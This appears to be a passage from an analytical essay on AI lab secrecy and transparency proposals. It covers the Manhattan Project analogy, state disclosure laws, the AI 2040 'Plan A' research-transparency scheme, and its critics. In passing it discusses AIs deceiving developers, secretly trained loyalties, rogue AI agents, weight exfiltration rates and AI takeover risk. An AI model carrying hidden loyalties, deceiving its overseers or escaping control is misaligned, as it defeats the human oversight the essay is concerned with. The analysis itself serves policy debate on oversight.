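One of his readers doubts that last part. Somebody has to choose the goals of a superintelligence, and if its developers make it loyal to humanity, it is only because they happened to be nice. The reader expects that if they went public and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would take it over. Openness doesn't remove this difficulty, though it would make it harder for the developers to choose those goals in private.

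### Was the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress?

Kokotajlo's main historical evidence is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He writes that the project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

Kokotajlo's claim is right about more than 500 members of Congress, but a handful of leaders did know about the bomb. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress authorised $800 million for it in 1944 under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. The National Constitution Center likewise notes that the leaders of both houses knew. Others asked but were not told. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded a suspicious senator, Harry Truman, to drop his investigation. A memo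 by Patterson (1945), the Under Secretary of War, records how upset Representative Albert Engel was when the department refused to give him details.

He also says that the Manhattan Project was kept secret partly for fear that Congress would cut its funding. The official history, as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), gives other reasons: patriotism, loyalty to the troops, and keeping information from the enemy. But an official history might not mention a fear of Congress. As for the Soviet Union, 24/7 Wall St.'s *20 Little-Known Facts About the $2 Billion Manhattan Project* (2025) reports that moles got into the project, and the official history counts about 100 suspected espionage cases. Kokotajlo gives no source for what Stalin himself knew, but his comparison needs only the weaker claim that secrecy worked better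 against most of Congress than against a foreign power, which seems fair.

The comparison has other limits. The War Department told congressional leaders about the bomb because it needed money from Congress. An AI company gets its money from investors and customers, so it has a reason to advertise its progress to them and less reason to tell Congress anything. The War Department could also rely on wartime loyalty to keep stories out of the press, which few technology executives could do today. Edmondson recounts that one of the legislators who knew about the bomb apparently told a reporter about the $800 million, and that Speaker Sam Rayburn stopped the story by telling the reporter that a good American would not write it.

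### What would disclosure cost?

Leaks and outside guesses may not be enough to replace disclosure. A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that everyone already knows which problems come next, such as longer tasks, better memory and fewer hallucinations, so a company that was months ahead would probably be ahead on those. But guessing that a model has better memory doesn't tell anyone whether it is deceiving its developers. Another reader thinks that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening, but that without a credible source, everyone else can dismiss it as hype. The Manhattan Project's investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, mostly accidental, yet the bomb stayed secret from the public.

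Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure would let bad actors learn some things sooner. He would keep the weights from them and closely monitor outside researchers who used internal models. One reader thought it significant that AI companies don't share versions without safeguards even with academics. Others thought the risk would be manageable if each researcher had limited use of the model and people audited a small sample of the transcripts. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview suggests that the concern about bad actors applies mainly to wide access. The company published its evaluations of the model but gave access only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

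Kokotajlo replies that people exaggerate how much openness would help China, particularly project leaders and officials, who would prefer secrecy anyway. He says China will probably learn about the capabilities by spying and hacking, and a safety case wouldn't help it go faster. Lifland and colleagues similarly expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and maybe the weights too.

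This reply would be weaker if companies improved their security, as Paul Christiano wants them to. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their weights and research secrets. A company with that level of security could still publish its test results and safety case, but it would have more to lose by doing so, because China would not already know most of it.

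The objection about other American companies is harder to answer. As one reader notes, they probably don't spy on each other as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn more from disclosure than China would. Disclosure could show them which line of research works and help them raise money, and they could train cheaper models on the outputs of the leader's AI. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would benefit in the same way. Kokotajlo can reply that these rivals are already racing as hard as they can, but they may be working on the wrong things, and disclosure could correct that.

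Another reader answers that what matters is whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety. If it wouldn't, secrecy protects a lead that does the public little good. The strength of the objection also depends on the size of the speed-up, which Kokotajlo does not estimate. Even a few weeks might matter in a race as close as the one in AI 2027.

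## What openness do they propose, and would it prevent a concentration of power?

Between October 2024 and September 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published four sets of proposals for making AI development more open. Under most of them, outsiders would learn what a company has built, and under *AI 2040: Plan A* they would also learn how to build it. This matters for the balance of power because knowing about a committee's AI does not give outsiders an AI that can match it.

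### Telling the public what exists

Kokotajlo wrote the first set with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. The two had disagreed about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor had just vetoed, but they agreed that the public can't debate AI policy without knowing what companies are building. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require:

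1. When a company first observes a major new capability, it tells the public that the capability exists, but not how it was achieved. It could report anonymously through the federal AI Safety Institute.
2. It publishes its Spec, so that people know which goals and principles it trains its AIs to follow.
3. It publishes its safety cases, with redactions where necessary. Anyone can criticise them, but no regulator has to approve them.
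4. The law protects employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, with the wording of SB 1047 as a starting point.

With these measures, the public in the AI 2027 scenario would probably have heard about Agent-2 in January 2027, instead of learning about Agent-4 from a leak in October. Voters would have learned from a published Spec who was at the top of the chain of command, which the Vice President avoided telling them.

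But each measure has a gap. The company's own safety plan determines which capabilities count as major, so a company whose plan omits political strategy need not announce that its AI excels at it. A published Spec doesn't prove that the company trained its AI to follow that document and nothing else. And if a chief executive can legally order the creation of successor AIs that are loyal to him, as AI 2027 suggests, an employee who reports the order would have to argue that it poses an extreme risk.

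The AI Futures Project proposes more openness in its 2025 essay on secrecy. Chief executives would publicly promise not to train AGI in secret, even if they found they could. Once its models reached a certain benchmark score, a company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to all the models it was still using internally. It would also keep a public safety case up to date, and its employees could criticise it on social media without permission.

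Kokotajlo's estimate of 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower is about right as a count of people. Ten thousand outsiders would be 200 times as many as 50 insiders checking a model, and 1,000 times as many as the ten alignment staff in AI 2027's silo. If each outsider could spare only one day a week, the first ratio would fall from 200 to 40.

State laws require much less openness about models that companies use only internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework that includes how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But the public has no right to see the summaries, and developers have to publish a report on a model only when they release it. The law defines catastrophic risk by deaths,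 injuries and property damage, so a bloodless seizure of power would probably not count.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors might learn about a hidden model, but none of the three laws appears to require a company to tell the public that it has built AGI it hasn't released. Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law would likewise require a system card only when a company deploys a model. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain uses the same gap to keep Britain's AI Security Institute uninformed.

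Even the 2025 measures would leave decisions with what Kokotajlo calls the same tiny group of biased people. Disclosure constrains that group only if it reaches people who can act on it, such as courts, legislatures or employees willing to quit. Disclosure may also help the wrong people, as in AI 2027, where the White House responds to the leak about Agent-4 by creating the Oversight Committee.

### Opening the research itself

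The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario of what its authors think should happen. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Its central term is total research transparency, which means that outsiders can see AI research in nearly the same detail as the people doing it.

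The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that companies would still own their data centres but would do research in different ones from those that serve customers. In the research centres, the code, the prompts and the AIs' written reasoning would go into a database that the public could query. The weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive things would go into a second database that no human could read, including the company's own staff. Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

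Customers would keep more privacy. Most of their ordinary conversations could go unrecorded, but only if they used models somewhat behind the frontier. AIs doing dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to leave logs.

The plan limits the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second to stop anyone from stealing the weights. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that stealing a model over the network would take decades, which seems optimistic. At one megabyte per second, about 32 terabytes could leave in a year, and a thief with the whole channel could take a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in less than twelve days. The limit therefore works only if models become much larger, or if outsiders can spot stolen weights in the public copy of everything that leaves.

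The two governments would not have to trust each other. Alexander explains that they would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move those to licensed data centres. Each side's auditors and monitoring devices could check what the other was doing there. He thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop. If one side cheated, the other could destroy its data centres. To make this possible without a war, America would build its new centres in Mongolia and China in Canada.

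*AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers less open versions. In one, researchers work inside a secure area, and auditors from both countries publish redacted reports. In another, the researchers and auditors can't leave or send information out. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency, 47% with redacted reports, and 14% under the sealed version. It prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects that use leaked algorithms.

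The leaks are partly intended, because the same published algorithms that would help a secret project would also let smaller companies catch up. But about a third of the progress would stay private, perhaps mostly as large datasets, and a company that knows the algorithms still needs enough chips to use them.

### Would it stop a small group from taking over?

The main argument is that a committee with the only army of superintelligences can rule, but would find this much harder if many companies in many countries had similar armies. Customers could also demand AIs that served them faithfully, because they could switch to another company. If a government used its AIs to spread propaganda, its citizens might be able to ask a foreign AI for the truth, unless the government blocked it.

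Plan A would do the most against exclusive access, one of the three dangers that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. A plotter's opponents could buy equally good advice from another company and use it to stop the coup.

Openness would also make secret loyalties much riskier. If researchers found that an AI favoured its developer, outsiders could check how the company had trained it and judge whether the bias was deliberate. Kokotajlo compares this to the list of ingredients on food. *AI 2040 transparency plan* goes further and says that total transparency "basically kills this threat". But the database would still contain some training data that no human can read, and someone could hide a loyalty there. Doing so would be very risky, because American and Chinese monitors might catch it and outsiders could test partly trained models for it. The plan also concedes that the two governments could keep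 such a secret if they colluded.

Even with transparency, a leader could openly replace people with AIs that obey only him. Everyone would see it happen, but a President with enough loyal AIs might not care. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said public knowledge would not be enough to stop a President who wanted to become a dictator. He suggested honest AI advisers for voters and limits on the use of AI for persuasion as further protections. He also said that spreading AI among several companies could still produce an oligarchy of "a dozen CEOs and three presidents". He claims that Plan A would concentrate power less than the alternatives he has considered, though power might still be more concentrated than it is today.

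### Who would make the decisions?

Plan A would move a lot of power from companies to governments. Each country would regulate its own companies, while the United States and China would agree on how capable AIs could become and which training methods were too dangerous. Alexander describes the other countries as observers who don't really get a vote. Plan A doesn't give legislatures and courts a veto over the deal, but they would have much better evidence than they do now, and could more easily tell whether a regulator was punishing a reckless company or a political enemy.

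*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises this lack of procedure. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice when a majority of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it is unsafe. The critique argues that this leaves the outcome to brute force, and that neither government would let its rival threaten its data centres without first agreeing on rules for settling disputes. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He thought openness and mutual deterrence would be a big improvement on the present even without one.

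A reader raised a more basic problem in the discussion that followed, arguing that governments able to carry out Plan A could also carry out a slightly different plan in which they kept the power for themselves, and would have every reason to prefer it. The reply was that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than a single dictator.

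Plan A has a version of the committee's weakness, since its members watch each other and this protects outsiders only while the members disagree. The protection would be stronger than in AI 2027 because the members would be rival states, their companies would compete, and journalists could read the research logs. Washington and Beijing would also find it harder to hide a bargain like the one behind AI 2027's decoy treaty, but they could still agree in public to end the transparency.

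### Could it happen?

The AI Futures Project's estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from about 5% to 20%. Under the plan, leading companies would lose the technical secrets that keep them ahead, and the United States would give up its lead in algorithms. Kokotajlo argues that governments could force the companies to comply, that the United States would keep its lead in computing power, and that giving up the lead in algorithms might persuade China to sign.

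Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, supports the idea but expects something weaker. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes preparing a report on the risk of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta losing control of their AIs. METR had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask the companies to describe their training in detail. The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when its members later talked to more people, they heard many new ideas.

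With total transparency, outsiders could examine what companies were doing before deciding what mattered, and could check for themselves whether companies followed the rules. But Cotra calls it "a very tall order" and thinks a more limited system of outside auditors is more likely. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with several independent auditors who could check the underlying evidence. His reservation is that everyone would then have to trust them to be honest and competent. METR's experience shows that auditors who can't talk freely become another small group with secrets.

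Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the most serious objection to the deal itself. Plan A holds back software while the world builds far more chips, so that, according to Forethought, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 or a single day in 2040. One project could then gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone else reacted, so Plan A would have made a dictatorship more likely.

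The AI Futures Project knows about this problem, which is why its plan relies heavily on the threat to destroy data centres. Forethought doubts that the threat is credible, because a government that caught its rival cheating would have to act within days, or perhaps hours, and would lose its own data centres when the rival retaliated. It might prefer to race instead. China would also be in a stronger position than it is today, and if it won that race, Forethought thinks the likely result would be a single global dictator. Forethought would prefer to limit chips first and let software improve slowly. It is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

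In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both countries would have their own views about hosting a superpower's most valuable targets. He also warns that such exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first during a false alarm.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a worried American government wouldn't use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. This doesn't happen in Plan A partly because the story assumes, as Alexander says, that America makes only good choices. But in AI 2027, which was meant as a prediction, the President does use the Act. A public that had learned to fear AI companies might well support him.

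### Smaller steps

In September 2026, Kokotajlo asked the Senate for two things that Congress could require without waiting for China, one of which was much fuller access for outside investigators. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving groups of rogue AI agents, and had given it only six days on site. Kokotajlo compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

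The other was a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for AI research. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for this, and suggested cutting the share to, for example, 10%. That would reduce the computing power for research by 80% and nearly double the amount for customers, safety work and other uses. The same executives would stay in charge, but a six-month lead would give them a smaller advantage because research would be slower. Companies might try to evade the limit by disguising research as customer service, and investigators with only six days and one permitted topic would struggle to catch them.
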